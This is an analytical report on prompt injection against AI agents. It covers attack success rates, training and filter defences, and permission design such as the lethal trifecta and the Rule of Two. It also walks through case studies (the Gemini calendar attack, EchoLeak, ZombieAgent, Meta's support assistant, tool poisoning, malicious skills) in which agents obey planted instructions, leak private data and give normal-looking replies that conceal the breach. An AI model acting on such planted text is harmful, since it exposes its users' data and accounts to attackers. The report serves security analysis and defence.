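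The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to test whether attacks carry over. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past a strong model can therefore expect it to work on many weaker ones, though 44 attacks are a small sample. One template, with minor changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

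Participants spread their effort unevenly, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. The organizers also turned off extended reasoning for most of the models. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages because it stayed largely stable throughout the competition.

### What repeated attempts do to the odds

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is:

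```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Setting this equal to one half gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*). At the competition's lowest rate, 0.5 per cent, *n* is 138.3, so the attacker's chance of at least one success first exceeds one half on the 139th attempt. At 8.5 per cent, *n* is 7.8, so eight attempts are enough. The difference matters much more if each attempt costs money or risks discovery than if the attacker only has to send another email.

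Developers and testers have published success rates for several numbers of attempts, so readers can check the formula. The figures below for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures for the two later models.

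| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen-based work, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

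The formula predicts too many successes in every row, and the error grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because the starting rate is an average over easy and hard situations. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones but make little progress in the hard ones.

Suppose half of all deployments resist an attack completely and the other half fail 1 per cent of the time. The average failure rate is 0.5 per cent, although neither half fails at that rate, and the formula gives even odds of a breach after 139 attempts. In fact the attacker would succeed in about 38 per cent of deployments, because each vulnerable deployment would have a 75 per cent chance of being breached and the rest would have none.

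Attempts can also depend on one another in a way that helps the attacker, who learns from each failure. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against several models began to accumulate much faster when participants discovered a template that worked widely. The success rate also depends on the strength of the attacks. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts in the competition, which included many poor ones, and in 4.7 per cent of single attempts with attacks that Gray Swan rated as very strong.

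The published averages don't include what a company needs to know when deciding whether to use a controller. It needs to know how often attacks would succeed with its own tools and data, when the attackers have a reason to target it. It also needs to know how many attempts an attacker could make before someone noticed.

### Rates for the models of 2026

The competition tested models from 2025. Gray Swan has repeated it several times since, and the newest models from some developers do much better on its later tests. The December 2026 figures come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

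| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | July 2026 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | December 2026 | Fakti |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December 2026 | iAfrica |

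The July and December tests may use different attacks, so their results don't support a combined ranking. Within the December group, the best and worst models differ by a factor of about forty. Google's models ranked last in the first competition and later ranked first, which supports the view that training can reduce the problem considerably. The most vulnerable models in the table have open weights, and a company that runs such a model itself may not have a provider's safeguards.

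Results also vary with the kind of work, so a buyer can learn little from a single figure. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded on screen-based tasks. It also reports that an attacker that adapted to the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03 per cent of coding attempts, or 2.09 per cent with additional safeguards. The tests may have differed, so these figures do not show that the newer model is less secure when coding.

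A good result against a fixed attack is even weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of eleven open-weight models against the same fixed attack message in two simulated workplaces. Several had attack success rates at or near zero, including Kimi K3, at 0.0 and 0.2 per cent. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a rate of 64.7 per cent on Gray Swan's tracker. The gap is so large that the difference in attacks is a more likely cause than the difference between versions.

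Reflection's model, Beam, had rates of 3.1 and 3.6 per cent in the fixed test. Gray Swan then attacked Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade found a working attack in most scenarios. Reflection therefore reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second measure is the relevant one for a determined attacker.

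### Training and filters

Developers have tried to supply the missing separation through training. In the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer's rules outrank the user's requests, and tool results carry no authority. Developers train the model on conflicts between these levels and reward responses that obey the higher one. Ye and colleagues' findings explain why this helps only partly. A model can learn the ranking and still place a piece of text at the wrong level.

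SecAlign, by Chen and colleagues (2025), uses preference training. Each training example pairs an input containing a planted instruction with two responses, one that does the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction. Training raises the probability of the first response relative to the second. Participants in the Gray Swan competition successfully attacked a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model. Their success rate climbed more steeply after several thousand attempts, possibly because they had found an effective strategy and begun to reuse it.

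A developer can also restate the hierarchy in the system prompt. Reflection added a short policy to its harness telling the model to treat tool results as data and take instructions only from the user. This reduced Beam's rates to 0.3 and 0.0 per cent. On one test, it cut the rate of the open-weight model Inkling 1T from 43.4 to 1.1 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B improved less, from 38.6 to 11.6 per cent on the other test. The policy adds almost no overhead and is worth having, but Reflection tested it only against the one fixed attack and makes no claim about attackers who adapt to it.

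#### Adversarial retraining

Many developers generate successful attacks automatically and then retrain the model to resist them. But more attacks made for worse training in three of four tests in the study behind a system called PIPETTE, which Help Net Security describes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

Researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks for 69 per cent of the tasks, and the other produced 4,282 for 33 per cent. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each set of attacks, then tested both copies against three new attacks. At worst, the new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

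The researchers think the attack tools had stopped finding new techniques. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it rewords that trick for one task after another, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few techniques. PIPETTE sorts attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the model to check before each action whether it serves the user's request.

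Once two small models had been hardened, ready-made attacks succeeded against them less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, and one of the models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. The study used only forty tasks, and the researchers had picked ones on which simple attacks already worked. They do not claim that repetitive attacks account for the whole difference. Still, the study undermines the common practice of describing a red team's work by the number of successful attacks it collected.

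#### Filters in front of the model

An input filter is a separate classifier that examines outside text before the model reads it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines a filter called Prompt Shields with spotlighting, a technique that labels untrusted text so that its origin stays visible.

A filter that removes a suspicious email also removes any information the user needed from it. In the PIPETTE tests, the filter PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks of one type than retraining did, but the agent with the filter finished the user's task only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the retrained agent. A developer who counts only blocked attacks would choose the filter, even though most users would soon switch it off.

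Safeguards around the model can make these attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports tests with an attacker that adapted across 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Adding the company's older safeguards lowered the rate only slightly, to 7.6 per cent, while its improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4 per cent.

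### Attackers who adapt

Most defences look strongest when they are first published, because their developers test them against attacks that already exist. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues instead let attackers revise their methods as they worked against each defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite the study as showing that such adaptive attacks easily get past defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. Ye and colleagues cite it as showing that human testers reached success rates close to 100 per cent against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

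PIPETTE shows the same tendency on a smaller scale. Its hardened models stopped nearly all ready-made attacks, but attackers who rewrote their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. The researchers expect that more tries could raise that share.

Ye and colleagues consider this unavoidable as long as models recognize attacks by their patterns. Developers have to anticipate each new wording, and a model trained to be more cautious will also resist legitimate requests. If it learns to treat every instruction to upload a file as a possible attack, for example, its user can no longer count on it to upload files.

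An attack need not contain an instruction. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's automatic approval mode in which an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then targeted the same mode and succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time on a small sample. His website gave the agent no harmful orders, but was set up so that the agent, choosing a sensible next step for itself, ended up running his code.

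Neither training a model to ignore commands in tool results nor filtering for those commands addresses an attack of that kind. The missing protection was a limit on what outside code could do once it was on the machine.

### Evidence from products in use

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection in products with real users. Cross describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract data without any action by the user. Ye and colleagues cite work by Nassi and colleagues (2025), in which an emailed invitation was enough to locate a target, take data and turn on a boiler. Dziemian and colleagues list further demonstrations against products from 2024 and 2025, several by Rehberger.

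These cases show that commercial products were open to attack under realistic conditions, but not how many criminals have tried or how often they succeeded. Cross also attributes to IBM an average cost of $5.89 million for a breach caused by prompt injection, which implies that companies have already suffered such breaches. The figure doesn't show how common they are, and it comes from a secondary report.

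The competition showed that an agent can carry out a harmful action and then give a normal-looking answer, so a user may never learn that anything happened. A low number of reported incidents could therefore mean either that attackers rarely try this or that few victims have noticed.

According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter has warned that attackers increasingly use long passages resembling code, which models treat as genuine instructions.

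### Permanent weakness or manageable risk

David C's assessment for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. OpenAI acknowledged the same possibility in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The experiments on role confusion offer an explanation for why this might be so. Attacks also transfer between models from different companies, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to any one of them.

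The opposing case is that attacks on the best models rarely succeed. The same article reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and its headline suggests that prompt injection may be solved. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet", in a remark Willison reposted. If the best models fail on 0.2 per cent of single attempts and continue to improve, a company could treat prompt injection like fraud, as a loss to monitor and keep small.

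The browser result is impressive but doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. The result also applies only to the attackers in that test. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark breaks models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security products and has an interest in that conclusion, but the experience with Claude Code's approval mode is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

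Willison wrote in 2025 that 99 per cent is a failing grade in application security. That standard is right where one successful attack exposes everything, because an attacker will keep trying until one works. It is too strict for a controller that can only draft text for a person to check, where a successful attack does little harm and a lower success rate is a real improvement. Attack success rates have fallen a long way, but no developer has shown that they will reach zero against an attacker who adapts. The acceptable rate therefore depends on what the controller's permissions allow it to do after an attack succeeds.

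## How borrowed permissions expose data

An attacker who steers a controller can use the permissions it has borrowed from its user. Computer scientists knew about this problem decades before language models existed, from a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler there could write debugging information to a file that the user named, and it also recorded statistics in a file in a system directory. To let it record the statistics, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

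One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to modify the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The access check had worked correctly. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, explains that the operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, and it did. The system did not check whether the user had that permission.

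Hardy considers and rejects having the compiler inspect file names. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, some people could legitimately write to the system directory, and that directory held sensitive files besides the billing records. The compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe only when the operators added a permission, and someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice that.

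According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the operators, and could not indicate which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and resources other than files also needed protection.

He prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file alone, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user without access to the billing file would lack a capability for that file and so could not pass one to the compiler.

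### Ambient authority

Authority is ambient when it applies automatically to everything a program does, no matter who caused the action. The compiler had ambient authority over the system directory, and a typical controller has it over every account its user has connected. A tool call that reads the mailbox runs with the user's rights even if a sentence in a stranger's email led to it.

The problem is harder to fix in a controller than in a compiler. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output for separate purposes, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A controller's tool calls can't be sorted this way, so capabilities help only if something other than the model decides which capabilities a task receives.

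Ordinary account security doesn't stop indirect attacks. After a login establishes who the user is, the service usually issues an access token, a piece of data that the harness attaches to each request to show that it may act for that user. The service checks that the token is valid and covers the operation. During an indirect attack, every check succeeds because the right person has logged in, the token is genuine and the user has permission to open the file. Stronger passwords and tokens that expire sooner don't help, because the attacker doesn't need to obtain either.

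Narrower tokens reduce the damage. If a token allows the harness to read a calendar but not change it, planted text cannot make the harness create an event. But the token still allows calendar searches, whether the user wanted them or an attacker's text caused them.

### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker who steers a controller may still be unable to steal anything. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three abilities that together expose a user to data theft:

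- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to the attacker

This kind of theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing from a session. Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily" exploit a controller that meets all three. Attack success rates against the best models have fallen since then, so "easily" is now too strong for some products. Checking for the conditions is still useful because it shows where theft is possible, which a success rate does not.

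Users can assemble the combination without noticing. A mail tool supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can send the user a message. GitHub's tool server supplied all three by itself because it could read public bug reports written by strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. But no vendor can do that when a user combines tools from several companies.

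Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Meta says that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, a controller should have no more than two of three properties in a session.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
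| Effect | Communicating externally | Changing state or communicating externally |
| Advice if all three are present | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads an inbox and sends replies. Its developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or have a person approve each draft to an unfamiliar recipient.

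Meta also allows a controller to switch between configurations during a session. For example, the controller might browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the web pages stay in the context window and can still influence later actions.

#### What the rules miss

The lethal trifecta covers theft but not sabotage, because an attacker who wants to delete files or cancel a meeting needs no outbound channel. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* describes an attack in which researchers used calendar invitations to control smart-home devices through Google's assistant Gemini. The Rule of Two covers this kind of harm because it includes sensitive systems and changes of state.

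A controller with only two of Meta's properties can still do harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair "Safe", but Meta claims only that its rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection. A controller that reads untrusted mail and private files, but can't act, can still give its user a false summary. One that reads the web and submits forms, but has no private data, can still send spam. One that accepts only trusted input can delete the wrong files by mistake, and it may still receive an outsider's text in a message that a trusted colleague forwards.

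Meta acknowledges several of these gaps, including false answers, spam and the agent's own mistakes. It also warns that users may approve an action without reading it. Both rules work only if someone correctly classifies what each tool can do, and outbound channels are especially easy to overlook.

### How data gets out

A controller can send data out through many functions that developers added for other reasons.

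| Channel | How the data leaves | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Message | An email or chat message carries it to the recipient | Nothing, if the controller can send without approval |
| Web request | The requested address can contain data, which the receiving server can record | Nothing |
| Rendered link | The link's address contains the data | Click the link |
| Rendered image | The browser requests the image from an address that contains the data | Display the reply |
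| Shared record | The controller writes the data where an outsider can read it, such as in a calendar entry or document | Nothing |

Fetching a web page sends information to the page's owner, even though it looks like a read-only operation. A developer who blocks email and file uploads but allows web access has still left a way to send data out.

Shared records are harder to identify because the controller never contacts the attacker. It writes to a service the user already trusts, and that service's sharing settings determine who can read the result. The security company Praetorian, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), says that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to is a potential channel, "regardless of how locked down the chat interface is". It becomes an actual channel if an attacker can read what the model wrote.

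### The Gemini calendar case

In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported an attack on Gemini that used a calendar entry as both the way in and the way out. Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's events so that it can answer questions about the user's schedule. The attack crossed four trust boundaries:

1. **From an outsider into the user's calendar.** The attacker sent an ordinary invitation with instructions in its description. The calendar stored this text alongside the user's own events.
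2. **From the calendar into the context window.** Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether Saturday was free. Gemini then loaded the relevant events, which put the attacker's text together with the user's question and private meetings.
3. **From the context window to an action.** The model requested a new calendar event, and the calendar tool created it with the user's permissions. The user had only asked a question, but no effective check compared the action with that request.
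4. **From private data into a shared record.** The new event's description contained a summary of the user's private meetings for a whole day. In many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read it.

Gemini's reply said only that the time was free, so the user had no reason to look for a new event.

Each permission was valid. The attacker was allowed to send an invitation, Gemini was allowed to read the calendar, and the user was allowed to create events. Google used a separate language model to look for malicious prompts, but the attack got past it. According to Miggo, a user could plausibly have given the same instructions, so the wording alone did not reveal an attack.

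A developer could have interrupted the attack by making Gemini ignore descriptions written by unknown senders, ask the user before creating an event, or make new events private by default. Each option has a drawback. For example, if Gemini ignored unknown senders, it could miss a meeting address in a new client's description.

The case also shows an advantage of Meta's wording. Creating a calendar event doesn't look like external communication, so a developer applying Willison's conditions would have had to know who could read the event to recognize it as such. Under the Rule of Two, creating the event counts as a change of state regardless of who can read it.

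Miggo says Google confirmed the findings and mitigated the vulnerability. Miggo's report describes a demonstration by its own researchers and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers employees' questions with passages it retrieves from their mail, files and chat history. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs attacked it with one email from outside the company. When an employee later asked about a subject the email appeared to cover, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material. Its answer included an image whose address contained private data, and the employee's browser sent that data out when it automatically requested the image.

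The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link. It only works if the victim asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email.

Restricting Copilot to employees did not stop the attacker, who never had to log in. Ravia compares the model to a "suid binary", a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights even when a program with fewer rights starts it. In this comparison, the email is the program with fewer rights, and it uses the model to reach data it could not reach itself.

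Several safeguards failed. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because the email's instructions seemed to address a human reader. A filter for external links did not recognize every way of writing one. The web page also let the browser load images only from permitted sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would forward a request to an outside address, which made the service a second confused deputy. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the same sequence of failures and recommends access rules that account for where data came from.

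Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. He also says that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. If so, customers depended entirely on Microsoft for a fix.

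### ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's connectors link it to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Radware's *ZombieAgent* points out that each connected service can be both a source of private data and an entry point for an attacker's instructions. A connected mailbox therefore meets two of Willison's conditions, and ChatGPT's ability to open web pages met the third.

OpenAI had already tried to close that outbound channel. Earlier attacks had put stolen data into web addresses, so OpenAI prevented ChatGPT from altering an address before opening it. But ChatGPT could still choose which of an email's addresses to open, and the sequence of addresses it opened could encode the stolen data. The defense lacked a limit on which destinations an outsider's email could introduce.

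Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later. According to the news aggregator Particle News, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if it appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly.

In its announcement, Radware (2026) notes that the requests came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer's firewalls and device logs would not have recorded the theft. Radware also claims that attackers are already exploiting this lack of visibility, but it gives no example. The company sells security products, and its evidence is its own demonstration.

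The researchers also caused damage without sending any data out. They changed a user's medical history in ChatGPT's stored memory, which led to misleading medical advice.

### Meta's support assistant

In 2026, attackers asked Meta's support assistant to change the email address on someone else's Instagram account, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The attack needed no hidden text. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

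Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the company's explanation. The assistant could have a password-reset link sent to an email address supplied by the person in the chat. The system should have checked that this address matched the one on the account, but a bug in separate code broke the check. Whoever received the link could set a new password, and could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

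The case closely resembles Hardy's compiler. The attacker named someone else's account, and the support system used its own authority to reset the password. Resistance to prompt injection would have made little difference, because the assistant's job was to help people who had lost access to their accounts. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for letting a support bot complete an account takeover in one step.

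Meta says in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and attributes the failure to the separate bug. That may be accurate, but it is a weak defence of the design, which let members of the public start a password reset protected by only one check, which was faulty. The assistant would have failed the Rule of Two because it took requests from strangers, had access to a sensitive system and could change that system's state. The lethal trifecta fits less well, since the attackers' immediate aim was to control accounts.

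The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta's letter describes its count of 37 people in Nebraska as an upper bound because some owners may have accessed their accounts legitimately. The national total is probably an upper bound too. This is the only one of the four cases with known victims, and the attack required the least technical skill. A defaced public account is much easier to notice than a leaked meeting summary, so the other kinds of attack may be more common than the known cases suggest.

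Meta says it disabled the assistant and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hijackings continued for a day after Meta declared the problem fixed. Meta plans to repair the email address check before relaunching the assistant. That check is ordinary code outside the model, so it can reject a mismatched address however the attacker words the request.

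## Attacks through third-party tools and skills

An attacker can also reach a controller through the extensions its user installs. Pirch and colleagues compare tool servers to device drivers and skills to installed programs. Malicious drivers and programs are old problems, and some of the defences against them also work for extensions.

An operating system may display a driver's description but never acts on it, whereas a tool's description goes into the context window, where the model may follow any instructions it contains. A skill consists mostly of instructions. An extension can therefore do harm without containing any malicious code.

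### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means placing instructions for the model in a tool's description. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published in April 2025 with a demonstration on the coding agent Cursor.

The researchers connected Cursor to a tool server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. One file held login details for other tool servers, and another held a key for logging in to other computers. When the user asked for a sum, the model followed these instructions and the server received the files' contents.

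Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see that they included the key. Many products also show users a simplified version of the tool description that the model reads. Invariant Labs recommends showing the full description. That would help a careful user with a few tools, but someone with dozens is unlikely to read every description.

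The demonstration shows that one product had this weakness in 2025, but not how often such an attack succeeds. Newer models may resist instructions this crude.

### From publication to update

Publishing an extension can require almost no proof of identity. ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, required only a skill file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills there to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Nobody could have distinguished these accounts from honest newcomers in advance. Marketplaces for tool servers have the same weakness. The security company OX Security submitted a malicious test server to eleven of them, and nine accepted it without review. GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

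The ClawHub attackers also made their skills easy to find by giving them names similar to those of popular skills and inflating their download counts and ratings. Even uninflated popularity figures are a poor guide to safety. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. On skillsmp, 5.8 per cent of skills in the lowest popularity band and 6.6 per cent in the highest showed signs of malicious intent.

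Attacks at installation usually rely on a false claim that the skill needs other software to work. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them told the user or the agent to install something else first. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes one such skill, which posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. No antivirus program flagged it, because it contained almost no code. Its instructions led to a program on another site. On Macs, that program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency. There was no check on the software that the skill asked people to install.

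A malicious skill acts while the agent is working on a task, whereas an ordinary malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it. Theft by a skill can therefore look like part of the task. For example, *MalSkillBench* observes that a skill can present collecting passwords as part of setting up a login. Some skills also change what the agent does in later sessions, according to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026).

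#### One tool's influence on another

When a harness loads several tool servers, the description of one tool can change how the model uses another. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one whose only tool added numbers. The addition tool's description included a false requirement that all email go to the attacker's address. The model then sent the user's messages there, even when the user had named a different recipient.

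The attack worked even though the controller never called the malicious tool. A log of tool calls would show only calls to the trusted mail tool, with the wrong address among the arguments. Willison treats this as a confused-deputy problem. The malicious server had no permission to send the user's email, but the controller did.

An extension may also replace a trusted tool. In the assistants Pirch and colleagues studied, a malicious skill could substitute its own program for one the harness relied on. The harness would then run the malicious program even when the model requested the right operation. NemoClaw limits access to files and credentials but still allows this substitution. The researchers recommend that a harness fix its set of tools at registration and record where each one came from.

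#### Changes after approval

A user may approve a tool based on a harmless description that the publisher later replaces with a harmful one. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often the conditions for this attack arise. He downloaded the entire public MCP registry of 21,643 tool servers and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version.

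About 41 per cent had changed a description or a destination while every identifier stayed the same. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which are usually innocent. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying, because an installed controller would start sending its requests to another machine without notice. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

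Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. These figures probably understate how much servers change, because the registry does not record tool definitions, so a publisher can rewrite the text that the model reads without leaving a trace there.

Users often cannot inspect the code of third-party tools. Many tool servers run on the publisher's computers, so the user sees only requests and results. A skill can also depend on remote content. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill that gave advice on financial products. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of products and paid referral links from a website its publisher controlled. The publisher could therefore change the advice without updating the installed skill.

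### Counting malicious extensions

Estimates of how many extensions are malicious vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had the language model Gemini 3 Flash read each skill and summarize what it would do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted a skill as malicious only if it behaved harmfully in a test. They selected 4,287 candidates by searching for suspicious patterns and ran them in isolated containers with fake login details as bait. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 762 that triggered an alarm. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) counts skills that hide a harmful payload behind legitimate-looking functions. Pandey and colleagues used language models to examine each skill's files and the record of a test run, and to score the skill for malicious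 intent.

| Study | Extensions examined | Found |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Over 3,016 OpenClaw skills | "Hundreds" with malicious characteristics |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two registries | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 skills from three marketplaces | 82 with hidden malicious payloads |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills from two marketplaces | 206 malicious and 132 suspicious (5.4% together) |
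| Kraishan | 14,353 tool servers | No openly poisoned tool descriptions |

Two of the studies covered skillsmp, and their results differ by a factor of about 35. Liu and colleagues confirmed that 0.19 per cent of its skills were malicious, while Pandey and colleagues found signs of malice in 6.6 per cent. The lower figure is a minimum, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and some skills wait for a trigger. The higher figure includes security testing tools, which make up about a third of the skills with any sign of malice. It also comes from a sample that left out the most and least popular skills. When Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 skills again, 16 per cent of the verdicts changed. Four of the five researchers on that study work for the companies Metano Labs and VulNow.

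VirusTotal distinguishes deliberate malware from careless programming, but it gives no separate totals for the two and no error rate. Its report is good evidence that a campaign was active in February 2026, but only weak evidence of how common malicious skills are.

The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. One publisher accounted for 314 of the malicious skills VirusTotal found, and one actor was behind 54 per cent of the confirmed cases in Liu and colleagues' data. A marketplace that catches a few prolific publishers could therefore remove most of its malicious skills at once.

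Liu and colleagues also found 632 harmful elements in the confirmed skills, 84 per cent of them in the written instructions and only 8.5 per cent in program code. A scanner that examines only code would miss most of these elements.

OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP tool servers, skills and ordinary packages from npm and PyPI, the main repositories of JavaScript and Python code. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22 per cent of the flagged MCP servers involved prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 per cent ran code on installation or import. Of the flagged skills, 26 per cent involved prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0 per cent ran code on installation or import, and 44 per cent contained instructions to send data out.

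These percentages refer only to components that OX had already flagged, not to all extensions, and the magazine does not report how many OX flagged. OX also sells security products. The survey helps explain how suspicious extensions work, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of extensions are dangerous.

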